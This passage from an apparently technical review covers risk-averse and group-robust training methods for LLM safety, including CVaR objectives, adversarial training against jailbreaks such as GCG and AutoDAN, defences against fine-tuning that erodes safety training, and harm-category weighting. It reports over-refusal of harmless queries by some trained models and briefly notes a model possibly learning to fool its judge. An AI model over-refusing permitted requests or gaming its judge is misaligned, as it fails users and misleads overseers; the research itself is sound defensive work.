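$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha,\,y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big(c(x,y)\big)\Big]$$

A developer can also pool everything and take the worst fraction $\alpha$ of all prompt-response pairs. To see the difference, imagine ten equally likely prompts. The model's response to prompt A always has a cost of 3. One response in ten to prompt B has a cost of 10 and the others cost nothing. Responses to the remaining eight prompts never cost anything. With $\alpha$ at 10%, the three objectives are:

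| Worst 10% of | Value | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, by mean cost | 3.0 | Prompt A only |
| Responses to each prompt | 1.3 | A's responses and B's harmful ones, each prompt counting for a tenth |
| All pairs | 3.7 | All of B's harmful responses and most of A's |

The tail over prompts misses B because B's mean loss is only 1.0. This omission is serious if users can try again, because an attacker who tries B twenty times has an 88% chance of getting at least one harmful response. The tail over responses catches B and so guards against an unlucky sample, but it does nothing for rare prompts because it gives every prompt the same weight, however badly the model does on it. If only one prompt in a million resembled A, A would contribute a millionth of the total.

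Pooling deals with both problems. The pooled value is never lower than either of the other two, because reweighting only the prompts, or only the responses, by a factor of up to $1/\alpha$ also reweights the pairs by up to that factor.

### Training on the worst responses

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, use the pooled tail. At each step, their algorithm draws a batch of prompts, samples one response to each, scores the responses with a reward model and updates the language model only on the lowest-scoring ones. Liu and colleagues describe the objective as a tail over the responses to each prompt, but the algorithm has only one response per prompt, so it ranks responses across prompts instead.

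A model trained only on its failures may have too few good responses to learn from. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore start from a model they have already fine-tuned on positive or non-toxic text. They train on the whole batch at first, then reduce it steadily until only the worst fraction $\alpha$ remains.

They tested the method on text completion, mostly with GPT-2, a small model from 2019. In one task, the model had to continue the opening of a film review in a positive tone. In the other two, it had to continue comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, or prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts dataset, without being toxic. The scores below are averages over the worst prompts in a sample of 5,000, and higher is better. The middle column shows results for ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which maximizes the average reward.

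| Task | Supervised fine-tuning | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | −2.47 | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| Wikipedia comments | 0.53 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 1.15 | 2.56 | 2.83 |

The film-review gain is the largest but the least certain, with standard deviations of 0.37 and 0.51 over three training runs. The standard deviations on the toxicity tasks are below 0.08. With the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J, the film-review score rose from −1.51 to −1.11 in a single run that covered 70% of the training data.

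Chaudhary and colleagues report that their model also did better than ordinary RLHF on average across all prompts. This is a little surprising, because ordinary RLHF maximizes the average. Perhaps neither model had much left to learn from the easy prompts, so dropping them didn't hurt performance.

A higher score doesn't always mean a better review. One sample prompt calls a film awful and its plot stupid, then breaks off after "The acting". The risk-averse model continues "was fantastic and I loved", which contradicts everything before it, but the classifier scores this much higher than the ordinary model's continuation. The fluency test would probably miss the problem because it measures perplexity, or how badly a model predicts a given text, on a fixed set of positive examples. Even so, perplexity rose from 44.3 to 47.4 with risk-averse training. Reducing $\alpha$ from 0.4 to 0.2 raised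 the average reward from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6.

Liu and colleagues, whose work appeared in September 2026, use the tail over responses to each prompt. They train one model that takes $\alpha$ as an input along with the prompt, so that the operator of a medical chatbot can choose a smaller $\alpha$ than the operator of a creative-writing tool without training a separate model. Because they maximize rewards, the threshold formula has its signs reversed:

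$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_{\eta} \Big\{ \eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\eta - G)_+\big] \Big\}$$

Here $G$ is the reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference model. Each training round draws a batch of prompts, picks a value of $\alpha$ for each and samples several responses. A small second network predicts the threshold $\eta$ for each prompt and its $\alpha$. The extra parameters that adapt the language model to $\alpha$ add about 1% to its size.

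The main experiments used Pythia-70M, which is even smaller than GPT-2. Liu and colleagues trained it with $\alpha$ at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested it at values in between. They also trained models for a single $\alpha$ with the method of Chaudhary and colleagues. In the table, the safety scores are the negative of a harmfulness cost and the review scores are probabilities of positive sentiment.

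| Training | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Reviews, worst 20% | Reviews, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1 only | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| α = 0.5 only | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| α = 0.9 only | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Same α as the test | 8.58 | 9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| One model, adjustable α | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The adjustable model performs almost as well as models trained for the exact $\alpha$ used in the test. The results for models trained at a single $\alpha$ are more useful for deciding whether to train on the tail at all. On safety, the model trained for the worst 10% of responses did better than the one trained for the worst 90%, even when the test covered 80% of the responses. On film reviews, training for the worst 10% lowered the score on the broader test from 0.89 to 0.79, but this drop is uncertain because the standard deviations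 were about 0.25 over five runs.

These scores come from the same kind of automatic scorer that was used in training, so Liu and colleagues also had a larger language model judge the responses. On safety at $\alpha = 0.2$, the judge rated the model trained for that $\alpha$ above the adjustable one 56% of the time, and most other comparisons between the two were closer. The researchers report comparable performance on Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They have no general rule for choosing $\alpha$, and warn that someone could misuse the setting to make a model less careful.

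A developer can also limit tail risk without retraining the model. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) sample several responses to each prompt, discard those that an automatic scorer rates as too harmful, and decline to answer if none remain. They use a set of responses rated by people to choose the scorer's cut-off, so that the CVaR of the human ratings, over prompts and responses together, stays below a limit with a chosen level of confidence. Given enough rated prompts, the limit holds even if the scorer often disagrees with people, but a bad scorer makes the system discard more good responses. The guarantee applies only to new prompts from the same population as the rated ones, so it doesn't cover attackers who search for unusual wordings.

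### Exponential weights in safety training

*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, published in May 2026, directly tests exponential weights against attacks on chat models. Its method, WARDEN, adds these weights to three existing adversarial training methods, CAT, CAPO and MixAT. For each harmful prompt, these three methods search for a small change to the prompt's embedding (the numbers that represent its words inside the model) that makes a harmful response more likely. They then train the model to prefer a safe response despite the change. MixAT also includes attacks written as ordinary text.

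All three methods average the resulting losses. WARDEN replaces the average over a batch of $B$ prompts with

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \Big\{ \lambda\epsilon + (\lambda+\kappa)\log\Big(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} e^{L_i/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Big) \Big\}$$

where $L_i$ is the loss on prompt $i$ after the attack. This is the log-sum-exp formula with $\lambda + \kappa$ as the temperature. The constant $\kappa$, between about 0.05 and 0.5 in the experiments, puts a floor under the temperature, so that tiny differences in loss can't produce extreme weights. The attacks, the optimizer and any harmless training data stay as they were in the original method, which makes this a fairly clean test of the weighting.

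WARDEN has two main variants. The "optimized" variant solves for the temperature $\lambda$ again at every step. The slope of the objective with respect to $\lambda$ equals the radius minus the KL divergence of the current weights from equal weights. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ if the weights are outside the ball and lowers it if they are inside, narrowing the search interval until the weights are on the edge or $\lambda$ reaches zero. In the ten-prompt example with a radius of 0.1, $\lambda$ would settle at about 3.3. The "learnable" variant makes $\lambda$ an extra parameter that gradient descent changes gradually along with the model.

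Both variants compute the weights within a batch, so a prompt's weight depends on which other prompts are in the same batch. If a batch contains two very hard prompts, they share the extra weight. If all the prompts in a batch are easy, the extra weight goes to one that the model already handles fairly well.

The experiments covered four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The attacks targeted 40 harmful behaviours from HarmBench, a standard test set, and were of four kinds: direct requests, jailbreaks written by people, and two automated attacks, AutoDAN and GCG. A separate test measured how many of 40 simple, harmless queries the model still answered. The table shows the attack success rate averaged over the four kinds, followed by the share of harmless queries answered, both as percentages.

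| Model and base method | Attacks, base | Attacks, learnable | Attacks, optimized | Harmless, base | Harmless, learnable | Harmless, optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, CAT | 7.5 | 3.9 | 6.3 | 90 | 100 | 97.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6 | 19.8 | 12.1 | 97.5 | 55 | 47.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, MixAT | 1.3 | 0 | – | 97.5 | 100 | – |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1 | 38.6 | 20.6 | 97.5 | 95 | 95 |
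| Llama-2-7B, CAT | 10.6 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Llama-2-7B, CAPO | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 85 | 97.5 | 97.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.3 | 0 | 4.5 | 100 | 65 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B, MixAT | 3.1 | 1.3 | – | 90 | 100 | – |

The largest improvement was for CAPO on Mistral. The optimized variant cut the attack success rate from 44.1% to 20.6%, and the model answered only one fewer harmless query. Direct requests succeeded for 13 of the 40 behaviours, down from 27. A difference that large is unlikely to come from the choice of behaviours. It also makes sense that the gain was largest where ordinary adversarial training had left the most failures.

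Most of the other gains are too small to be sure of. For CAT on Mistral, the improvement from 10.0% to 5.8% comes almost entirely from GCG, which succeeded on 7 behaviours instead of 13. With only 40 behaviours, that could easily be chance. Two training runs of the same method can also differ considerably. The Llama-3 CAT baseline is a retrained model with an attack success rate of 6.3%, but a published model trained with CAT scored 1.3% on the same test. That gap is larger than the optimized variant's gain on the same model and method, and the results table has no error bars to help distinguish the gain from variation between training runs.

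Some of the models became much less useful. With CAPO on Zephyr, the optimized variant answered 19 of the 40 harmless queries, compared with 39 for plain CAPO. With CAT on Llama-3, the learnable variant stopped every attack but answered only 26 harmless queries, while the baseline answered all 40. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* calls over-refusal the main exception to its good results and gives Llama-3 as the example, although the loss on Zephyr is larger. A chatbot that refuses about half of its users' simple, harmless questions would be unacceptable in almost any product, so the Zephyr result should count as a failure even though attacks succeeded about half as often.

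The existing safeguards weren't enough in these two cases. CAPO has no harmless training data and relies on its loss to keep the model close to its original behaviour. CAT trains on harmless data, and WARDEN leaves the loss on that data as an ordinary average. But the over-refusal was far from universal. On Llama-2, CAPO answered 34 harmless queries on its own and 39 with either variant of WARDEN.

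Further tests on Mistral with CAPO varied the radius and the treatment of $\lambda$. The attack success rate was lowest at a radius of around 0.1 and higher at larger radii. With a large radius, a few examples dominate each update. In the ten-prompt table, the effective sample size falls from 7.9 at a radius of 0.1 to 1.5 at a radius of 1.42. Those few examples may also be bad data, so some methods trim outliers before reweighting.

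The best radius for Mistral with CAPO may not suit other models, since the radii selected on validation data for the main results ranged from 0.05 to 0.8. The radius also doesn't predict how many harmless queries a model will refuse. Zephyr and Mistral both used 0.1 for the optimized variant of CAPO, but Zephyr answered 20 fewer harmless queries and Mistral only one fewer. On Llama-3 with CAT, the learnable variant used 0.55 and answered 14 fewer, while the optimized variant used 0.5 and answered just as many as before. A developer would have to test each new model for over-refusal, preferably on many more than 40 queries.

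Holding the temperature $\lambda$ constant at 5 gave an attack success rate of 53.6%, worse than the 44.1% of plain CAPO. Starting at 5 and letting training adjust $\lambda$ gave 36.9%, and solving for it at each step gave 20.6%. When solved for, $\lambda$ dropped quickly to much smaller values, while the learned $\lambda$ moved slowly from its starting point and so made less use of the radius. Developers who want to try exponential weights are probably safer setting a modest radius and computing $\lambda$ from the losses than choosing $\lambda$ directly.

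## Giving more weight to the worst-served harm category

A harm category is a more plausible worst case than the set of training prompts with the highest loss, because traffic can shift towards one category. Messages about self-harm may become more common after a celebrity's suicide, and a charity that uses the model on its crisis line may receive little else. The highest-loss prompts can be as unrelated as a coded request for a weapon, a misspelled question about tax and a long conversation about grief. Giving them all extra weight prepares the model for a mixture that no population of users is likely to send.

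Sagawa and colleagues give much the same reason for using groups. They warn that a ball around the training distribution can produce overly pessimistic models optimized for implausible distributions. Mixtures of groups can lie much further from the training data, but only in directions the developer has chosen. Suppose that 50 of 100,000 training prompts contain signs of suicidal intent. Moving all the weight onto those 50 requires a KL divergence of log(2,000), or about 7.6. A KL ball that large also lets all the weight fall on whichever 50 prompts have the highest loss. If the prompts with signs of suicidal intent form a group, group DRO can put all the weight on them without also letting it fall on the 50 highest-loss prompts.

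Groups also limit the influence of a single prompt. In the ten-prompt safety set, the mean loss is 1.075 for violence, 0.53 for self-harm and 0.23 for fraud, so violence is the worst category. If all the weight goes to violence, the prompt with loss 4.0 gets 25% of it, compared with 50% under CVaR at $\alpha = 0.2$. (The other three violence prompts have losses of 0.1 and probably small gradients, so the 4.0 prompt would still dominate the update.)

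Four violence prompts are too few to average out a labeling mistake, though. If the 4.0 comes from a wrong label and correcting it lowers the loss to 0.1, violence becomes the best category and self-harm the worst, at 0.53. One annotator's mistake would then have determined which kind of harm the training concentrates on. With ten violence prompts, nine of them at 0.1, the violence mean would be 0.49 even with the wrong label, so self-harm would still be the worst category. Larger categories don't help if annotators make the same mistake throughout.

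### The group DRO algorithm

The obvious way to minimize the highest group loss would be to train on the worst group alone until another becomes worse, but Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm that picked the worst group at each step unstable in some settings. Theirs keeps a weight $q_g$ for each of the $m$ groups and changes the weights gradually. The weights start out equal, and each step of training does the following:

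1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with every group equally likely, and draw an example from it.
2. Compute the model's loss $\ell$ on the example and multiply the group's weight by $\exp(\eta_q \ell)$, where $\eta_q$ is a small positive number that sets how fast the weights move.
3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Update the model by gradient descent, with the step scaled by the group's weight: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta\, q_g \nabla \ell$.

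In practice each step uses a batch of examples. The extra bookkeeping adds less than 5% to the training time.

When $\eta_q = 0.5$ and each step uses the mean loss of each of the three harm categories, violence has 41% of the weight after one step, self-harm 32% and fraud 27%. If the losses stayed the same for ten steps, the weights would be about 92%, 6% and 1%.

The losses change as the model learns. Suppose after those ten steps the model learns the difficult violence prompt and the violence loss drops to 0.1. Violence still has 92% of the weight, and self-harm doesn't overtake it for another 13 steps. The weights depend on the sum of all past losses, so a category that was hard early in training keeps a high weight for some time after the model has mastered it. A larger $\eta_q$ doesn't shorten the delay, because it speeds up the weight's rise and fall equally.

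Sagawa and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges when the loss is convex, meaning it has no separate valleys where training could get stuck. Their bound on the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps and grows slightly faster than the number of groups. Doubling the number of groups therefore takes a little more than four times as many steps to reach the same bound. The bound is only a rough guide for language models because their losses are non-convex.

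A developer who wants to find good category weights once and keep them fixed may not be able to reproduce the group DRO solution. With a convex loss, some fixed weights do give that solution, but finding them requires solving the group DRO problem first. With a non-convex loss, such weights may not exist. For example, one model might have a loss of 0 on violence and 1 on self-harm, a second the reverse, and a third 0.6 on both. Group DRO chooses the third model. No fixed weighting does, because at least one of the first two models always has a weighted average loss of 0.5 or less.

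Fixed weights also did badly when Sagawa and colleagues tried them on BERT with the groups based on negation words. The smallest of the six groups had 1,521 of about 206,000 training examples. With all groups sampled equally often, the model trained on each of those examples about 23 times as often as in an ordinary pass through the data.

| Training | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
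| Average loss | 82.8% | 66.4% |
| Equal sampling of groups | 81.2% | 64.8% |
| Group DRO | 81.4% | 77.7% |

Equal sampling made the worst group slightly worse than no weighting at all. Sagawa and colleagues think the model fitted the rare group so closely that it did worse on the others. Group DRO avoids this by reducing a group's weight as its loss falls, although its advantage here depended on stopping training early.

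### Grouping examples by how easily fine-tuning undoes them

Groups don't have to be topics. When a company lets customers fine-tune a model on their own data, that data can undo the model's safety training even if it contains nothing harmful. In *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) found that this damage is very uneven. They fine-tuned a safety-trained model on data with 0%, 10% or 20% harmful examples and checked which of the original safety prompts it began to answer harmfully. Adding harmful data roughly doubled the number of failures, but many prompts failed at all three levels. The prompts that failed also overlapped heavily across three different customer tasks.

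The fragile examples were often of kinds that were rare in the safety data. Ordinary safety training had given the model a low loss on them, but that loss rose more sharply than on other examples when the model's parameters changed slightly. A method that weighted examples only by their current loss might therefore have given them no extra weight.

The method, Vulnerability-Aware Alignment (VAA), first sorts the safety examples into two groups. The company can't know what its customers will upload, so it uses a stand-in: Alpaca, a public set of instructions and responses, with 10% harmful data mixed in. It fine-tunes a safety-trained model on this mixture and tests every safety example at $T$ points along the way. For example $i$, it counts

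$$\text{ForgotNum}_i = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{I}\left(\text{HS}_i^t > \text{HS}_i^0\right)$$

where $\text{HS}_i^t$ is 1 if the model responds harmfully at point $t$ and 0 if it doesn't, $\text{HS}_i^0$ is the same score before fine-tuning, and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true. Examples with a count above zero go into the vulnerable group and the rest into the invulnerable group. An example that fails once therefore lands in the same group as one that fails at every test.

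VAA then carries out the safety training with these two groups. At each step, an adversarial sampler draws group $i$ with probability $q_i$ and takes a batch of examples from it. The algorithm finds the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters would raise the loss on that batch fastest, and computes the loss a short distance $\alpha$ in that direction:

$$\epsilon_i = \alpha\, \frac{\nabla \ell_i(\theta)}{\|\nabla \ell_i(\theta)\|}, \qquad f_i(\theta) = (1-\lambda)\,\ell_i(\theta) + \lambda\,\ell_i(\theta + \epsilon_i)$$

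The perturbation $\epsilon_i$ simulates a customer's later fine-tuning, which will change the parameters. During training, $\lambda$ rises gradually from 0, where $f_i$ is the ordinary loss, to 1, where $f_i$ is the perturbed loss. A gradient step updates the model to reduce $f_i$, while the sampler multiplies $q_i$ by $\exp(\eta_q f_i/q_i)$ and rescales the probabilities.

Dividing by $q_i$ corrects for how often the sampler draws each group, since each step gives a loss only for the group drawn. If the sampler draws the vulnerable group 20% of the time and $f_i$ is 0.5, each draw counts as 2.5, which averages 0.5 per step. Without the correction, a group would gain weight just because the sampler drew it often.

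Chen and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on 2,000 safety examples this way, then fine-tuned it on four customer tasks with 10% harmful data. The harmful score is the percentage of responses to new malicious instructions that an automatic moderation model classified as harmful.

| Customer task | Ordinary safety training | VAA |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 32.9 | 20.0 |
| Topics of news stories (AG News) | 33.1 | 21.1 |
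| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 41.6 | 31.1 |
| General instructions (AlpacaEval) | 30.5 | 27.1 |
| Average | 34.5 | 24.8 |

The best of three competing defences, Vaccine, averaged 31.3. VAA didn't make the model worse at the customers' tasks, but it took about 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary safety training. It also helped when the customer's data was entirely harmless, lowering the score on SST-2 from 23.1 to 12.4. Still, the model answered a quarter of malicious instructions harmfully, which is far from safe. The gain was smallest on general instructions, which are closest to what people ask a chatbot.

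Further tests on SST-2 separate the effect of the groups from the rest of the method:

| Safety training | Harmful score |
|---|---|
| VAA | 20.0 |
| VAA with 10% of examples swapped between groups | 21.1 |
| VAA without groups | 26.4 |
| Sampling groups by inverse frequency | 28.6 |
| Vulnerable group only | 29.3 |
| Ordinary safety training | 32.9 |
| Invulnerable group only | 34.0 |

If the version without groups kept the weight perturbation, as seems likely, the perturbation and the groups each account for about half of the improvement. The groups don't have to be exactly right. With 1,000 test instructions, the difference between 20.0 and 21.1 could easily be due to chance. Training only on the vulnerable examples was much worse than using both groups, so the model still learned something from the apparently safe examples. As with BERT, weighting by inverse frequency was worse than not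 using groups, which suggests that the benefit comes from adjusting the weights during training.

Developers may not need to repeat the sorting for every model. Chen and colleagues reused the groups from Llama 2 to train Qwen2.5 7B, and after five passes through the customer's data its harmful score was 22.1, compared with 33.1 for ordinary safety training. An example that is fragile in one model thus seems likely to be fragile in another.

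### Grouping prompts by current success rate

VAA sorts the examples once, before training, while Prompt-GDRO, which Panaganti and colleagues published in January 2026, re-sorts its examples continually during training. It groups mathematics problems into bins that each cover a 10-point range of success rates, where at least one correct answer in eight attempts counts as a success. A problem changes bins only when its success rate crosses the boundary by some margin, so that it doesn't move back and forth by chance.

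For each bin $b$, the algorithm keeps a score $S_b$, which is a running average of the bin's mean loss, weighted toward recent batches. It multiplies the training signal for each problem by $\exp(\eta_q S_b)$, up to a fixed cap. Old losses count for less over time, so a bin loses its priority sooner than a group would in the algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues. The score uses the mean loss instead of the total, so a bin with few problems can still get a high weight.

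The share of test problems solved in at least one of eight attempts rose from 50.7% to 55.7% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, from 56.3% to 63.7% at 4 billion parameters and from 62.0% to 67.6% at 8 billion. These figures are for the best checkpoint of each run. In a smaller test on the MATH benchmark, Panaganti and colleagues compared Prompt-GDRO with uniform weights and with group DRO on fixed classes of problem. On the first attempt, the model solved 33.9% of problems in the worst group with uniform weights, 37.7% with fixed classes and 39.6% with Prompt-GDRO. The weight became concentrated on about 12 groups with fixed classes, while Prompt-GDRO kept it spread over about 24.

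Early in training, Prompt-GDRO favours problems the model can sometimes solve over those it can't solve, probably because of how it measures loss. The loss depends on each response's advantage, which is the response's score minus the mean score of all responses to the same problem, with that difference divided by the scores' standard deviation. If all four sampled responses are wrong, they have the same score and every advantage is zero. The loss then consists only of a penalty for moving away from the original model, so the problem adds almost nothing to its bin's score.

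Skipping hopeless problems for a while does little harm in mathematics, but it could be disastrous in safety training. If a model responded harmfully to a weapon request all four times, the advantages would also be zero. The method would give that prompt little weight, and even a large weight would have no effect because it would be multiplied by zero. A developer would have to supply a safe target response for such prompts, or use a judge that scores some harmful responses as worse than others.

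The success measure doesn't carry over to safety either. One correct answer in eight attempts shows that the model can solve a problem, but a safe model has to respond well all eight times. If a prompt draws a harmful response 10% of the time, eight attempts will almost always include a safe one, so the prompt would go into the bin for solved problems, even though there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight responses is harmful. For safety, prompts should be binned by how often any of the eight responses is harmful.

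Other parts of the method should work just as well for safety. Smoothing the losses, using means instead of totals and capping the weights are useful with harm categories, and sorting prompts by performance needs no category labels. However, a bin of prompts with similar success rates is not a population of users, so the main argument for groups, that each one represents a shift in traffic that could really happen, doesn't apply to Prompt-GDRO.

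### Deciding what counts as a category

Most developers would probably start with the harm categories in their own usage policy. The automatic judge in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a fairly typical list of ten categories, including fraud, self-harm, extremism, misinformation and sexual content involving minors. Group DRO treats a loss of 1.0 on misinformation the same as a loss of 1.0 on the sexual exploitation of children, unless the developer multiplies the group losses by severity scores.

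The group DRO objective also depends on how prompts are divided into categories. If all the prompts are in one group, group DRO is the same as training on average loss, and if every prompt is its own group, it trains for the single worst prompt. In the ten-prompt set after the correction, self-harm is the worst category, with a mean loss of 0.53. If the developer moves the self-harm prompt with loss 1.0 into a new category for eating disorders, the objective becomes the loss on that one prompt. If the developer instead merges self-harm with fraud, the combined category has a mean loss of 0.38. Somebody on the policy team may make such a change for reasons unrelated to training, but it will still change which prompts the training emphasizes.

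Training on the worst group can help even when the groups are somewhat wrong. Sagawa and colleagues trained a model to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, where blond men were rare. With groups based on sex and hair colour, its accuracy in the worst group was 86.7%. They then replaced sex with whether the person was wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses, which made 64 groups. Accuracy in the worst of the original groups fell to 78.9%, but a comparable model trained on average loss reached only 37.8%. But lipstick is a good proxy for sex in these photographs, and a developer who has missed a kind of harm may have no proxy for it among the groups.

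Small categories cause two problems. The first is noise. If a category makes up 0.5% of the training prompts, a random batch of 64 will contain none from that category 73% of the time, and when one does appear, it alone determines the category's measured loss. The second is overfitting, where the model memorizes the few examples it has and still fails on new ones. Sagawa and colleagues found this in a set of bird photographs with 56 images in the smallest group. The gap between training and test accuracy was 15.4 percentage points for that group and 1.0 for the largest.

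Their remedy is to add $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's number of examples and $C$ is a constant the developer tunes. With $C = 1$, a category of 25 prompts gets an extra 0.2 and one of 2,500 gets 0.02, so the small category receives weight even when its training loss is low. On the bird photographs, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. When they set $C$ too high, the small groups did better but the large ones did worse. Collecting more examples of the rare category, where possible, would avoid that trade-off.

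These problems can make group DRO worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026), in *STaR-DRO*, fine-tuned Llama models to label messages between patients and clinicians. The nine main categories had between 26 and 930 annotations each. On the three smallest of their four models, standard group DRO lowered F1, a score that reflects both missed and false labels, by an average of 1.9 points for main categories and 1.6 for subcategories.

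Their own method improved on ordinary fine-tuning by an average of 1.1 points. It smooths each group's loss over many batches, much as Prompt-GDRO does, and keeps the previous estimate when a group is missing from a batch. It also corrects for overlap by counting an example that belongs to two groups half as much in each group's average loss as an example that belongs to only one. Harmful prompts overlap in the same way. For example, a request for help finding an ex-partner's new address is about privacy and possibly violence. The results come from a labelling task with 448 training messages, so they show that the fixes are worth trying in safety training but not how much they would help.

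A large category can have a low mean loss even when the model fails badly on a few of its prompts. Suppose a category contains 1,000 prompts, of which 990 have a loss of 0.1 and ten, all using the same disguise, have a loss of 4.0. The category's mean is 0.14, lower than that of fraud in the ten-prompt set, so group DRO would give it hardly any weight, even though an attacker needs only that one disguise. Tests by Wang and colleagues suggest this pattern is common. They presented each harmful request in several forms, some plain and some wrapped in a jailbreak. On one set, GPT-5.2 handled 85% of prompts correctly, but it handled every form correctly for only 26% of requests.

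Grouping prompts by disguise as well as harm category would expose a failure like this one. However, ten harm categories and 20 known disguises make 200 combinations, many with almost no examples, and a new disguise would belong to none of them. Taking the CVaR within each category is more general, since it measures a category by its worst prompts without anyone having to identify what those prompts have in common. But it brings back the sensitivity to wrong labels that grouping was meant to reduce.

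### Making the better categories worse

A developer who wants all categories to be equally safe might add a penalty on the differences between them. Philosophers use the term levelling down for reaching equality by making the better-off worse off, and such a penalty can do exactly that. Wang and colleagues analyse an existing method, V-REx, that minimizes the average loss plus a multiple of the variance between groups. For two groups with losses $R_a$ and $R_o$, the objective is

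$$\frac{1}{2}(R_a + R_o) + \frac{\lambda}{4}(R_a - R_o)^2$$

Suppose that $R_a$ is 0.2, $R_o$ is stuck at 1.0 and $\lambda$ is 2. The objective is 0.6 + 0.32 = 0.92. If the better group worsens and $R_a$ rises to 0.5, the objective falls to 0.75 + 0.125 = 0.875. Training therefore favors this change, even though it makes the model less safe in one group and no safer in the other. The derivative with respect to $R_a$ is $\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\lambda}{2}(R_o - R_a)$, which is negative whenever $\lambda$ is greater than $1/(R_o - R_a)$, so the larger the gap between the groups, the smaller the penalty weight needed to cause the problem.

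Wang and colleagues tested this with different forms of the same request instead of harm categories. Some forms, such as multiple-choice questions, had answers that a program could check. Others were open-ended, and a model judged the responses less reliably. Adding the variance penalty to reinforcement learning on a Qwen model lowered safety accuracy from 96.9% to 82.2% on prompts like those in training. The share of requests that the model handled correctly in every form fell from 71.2% to 35.4%. These figures combine both kinds of prompt, so they don't show how much the penalty harmed performance on each.

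Their alternative treats the reliable form as a fixed target. It penalizes $(R_o - R_a)^2$ but ignores the penalty's effect on $R_a$, so it can close the gap only by changing the open-ended responses. Safety accuracy rose to 98.5%, and on prompts constructed differently it rose from 73.0% to 88.2%. The penalty still pushes down scores on open-ended prompts when they are better than scores on checkable ones. Wang and colleagues want this because they suspect that an unusually good score means the model has learned to fool the judge. A developer who adapted the method to harm categories would do better to penalize only the categories that fall short of the target.

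Group DRO neither rewards nor penalizes levelling down. In the example with losses of 0.2 and 1.0, the worst loss stays at 1.0 if the better group's loss rises to 0.5, or even to 1.0. The better group can deteriorate in practice because the weights add up to 1, so any weight that the worst category gains comes from the others.

Fodeh and colleagues avoid this by turning the weights into multipliers that never fall below one. Groups that are harder than a neutral baseline count for more than usual, up to a cap, and all other groups keep their ordinary weight. Adding the average loss to the group DRO objective would also penalize the model for getting worse at the easier categories.

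Neither change helps when the model can't improve much on the worst category. Responses to people in distress may have a high loss however well the model is trained, because there are many good ways to word them and clinicians disagree about which are best. Group DRO would then keep nearly all its weight on that category while the model stopped improving on fraud, where more training might have prevented real failures. One way around this is to weight categories by excess loss, which is the model's loss minus a reference model's loss.

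## Weighting data domains by how much they can still improve

Some text is harder to predict than other text, however well a model has learned it. A line of computer code may have only one or two sensible continuations. If the next word of a novel is equally likely to be any of eight, even a perfect model gives the right word a probability of one in eight, a loss of log 8, or about 2.1. Group DRO on raw loss could therefore treat novels as the worst group even when the model has nothing left to learn about them.

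The expected loss on text from a distribution $p$ has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[-\log p_\theta(x)\right] = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

The first part, the entropy $H(p)$, measures how unpredictable the text is. The second, the KL divergence between the text's true distribution and the model's, is the only part that training can reduce.

Nobody knows the true entropy of novels or of conversations about self-harm, so developers estimate it with a second model, called the reference model. The excess loss on a text $x$ is the loss of the model being trained minus the reference model's loss, $\ell_\theta(x) - \ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$.

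Xia, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Sheared LLaMA*, estimate that a certain model with 1.3 billion parameters would reach a loss of 0.746 on code from GitHub and 2.125 on C4, a collection of web pages. Take these as reference losses, and suppose that a partly trained model has the invented losses in the first column:

| Domain | Current loss | Reference loss | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 0.950 | 0.746 | 0.204 |
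| C4 | 2.150 | 2.125 | 0.025 |

Weighting by raw loss favors C4, where the model has almost reached the reference, while weighting by excess loss favors GitHub, where the gap is eight times as large. If each update multiplies a domain's weight by the exponential of its raw or excess loss, and the losses stay the same, ten updates from equal weights put over 99.9% of the weight on C4 with raw loss and 86% on GitHub with excess loss.

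### Topic CVaR

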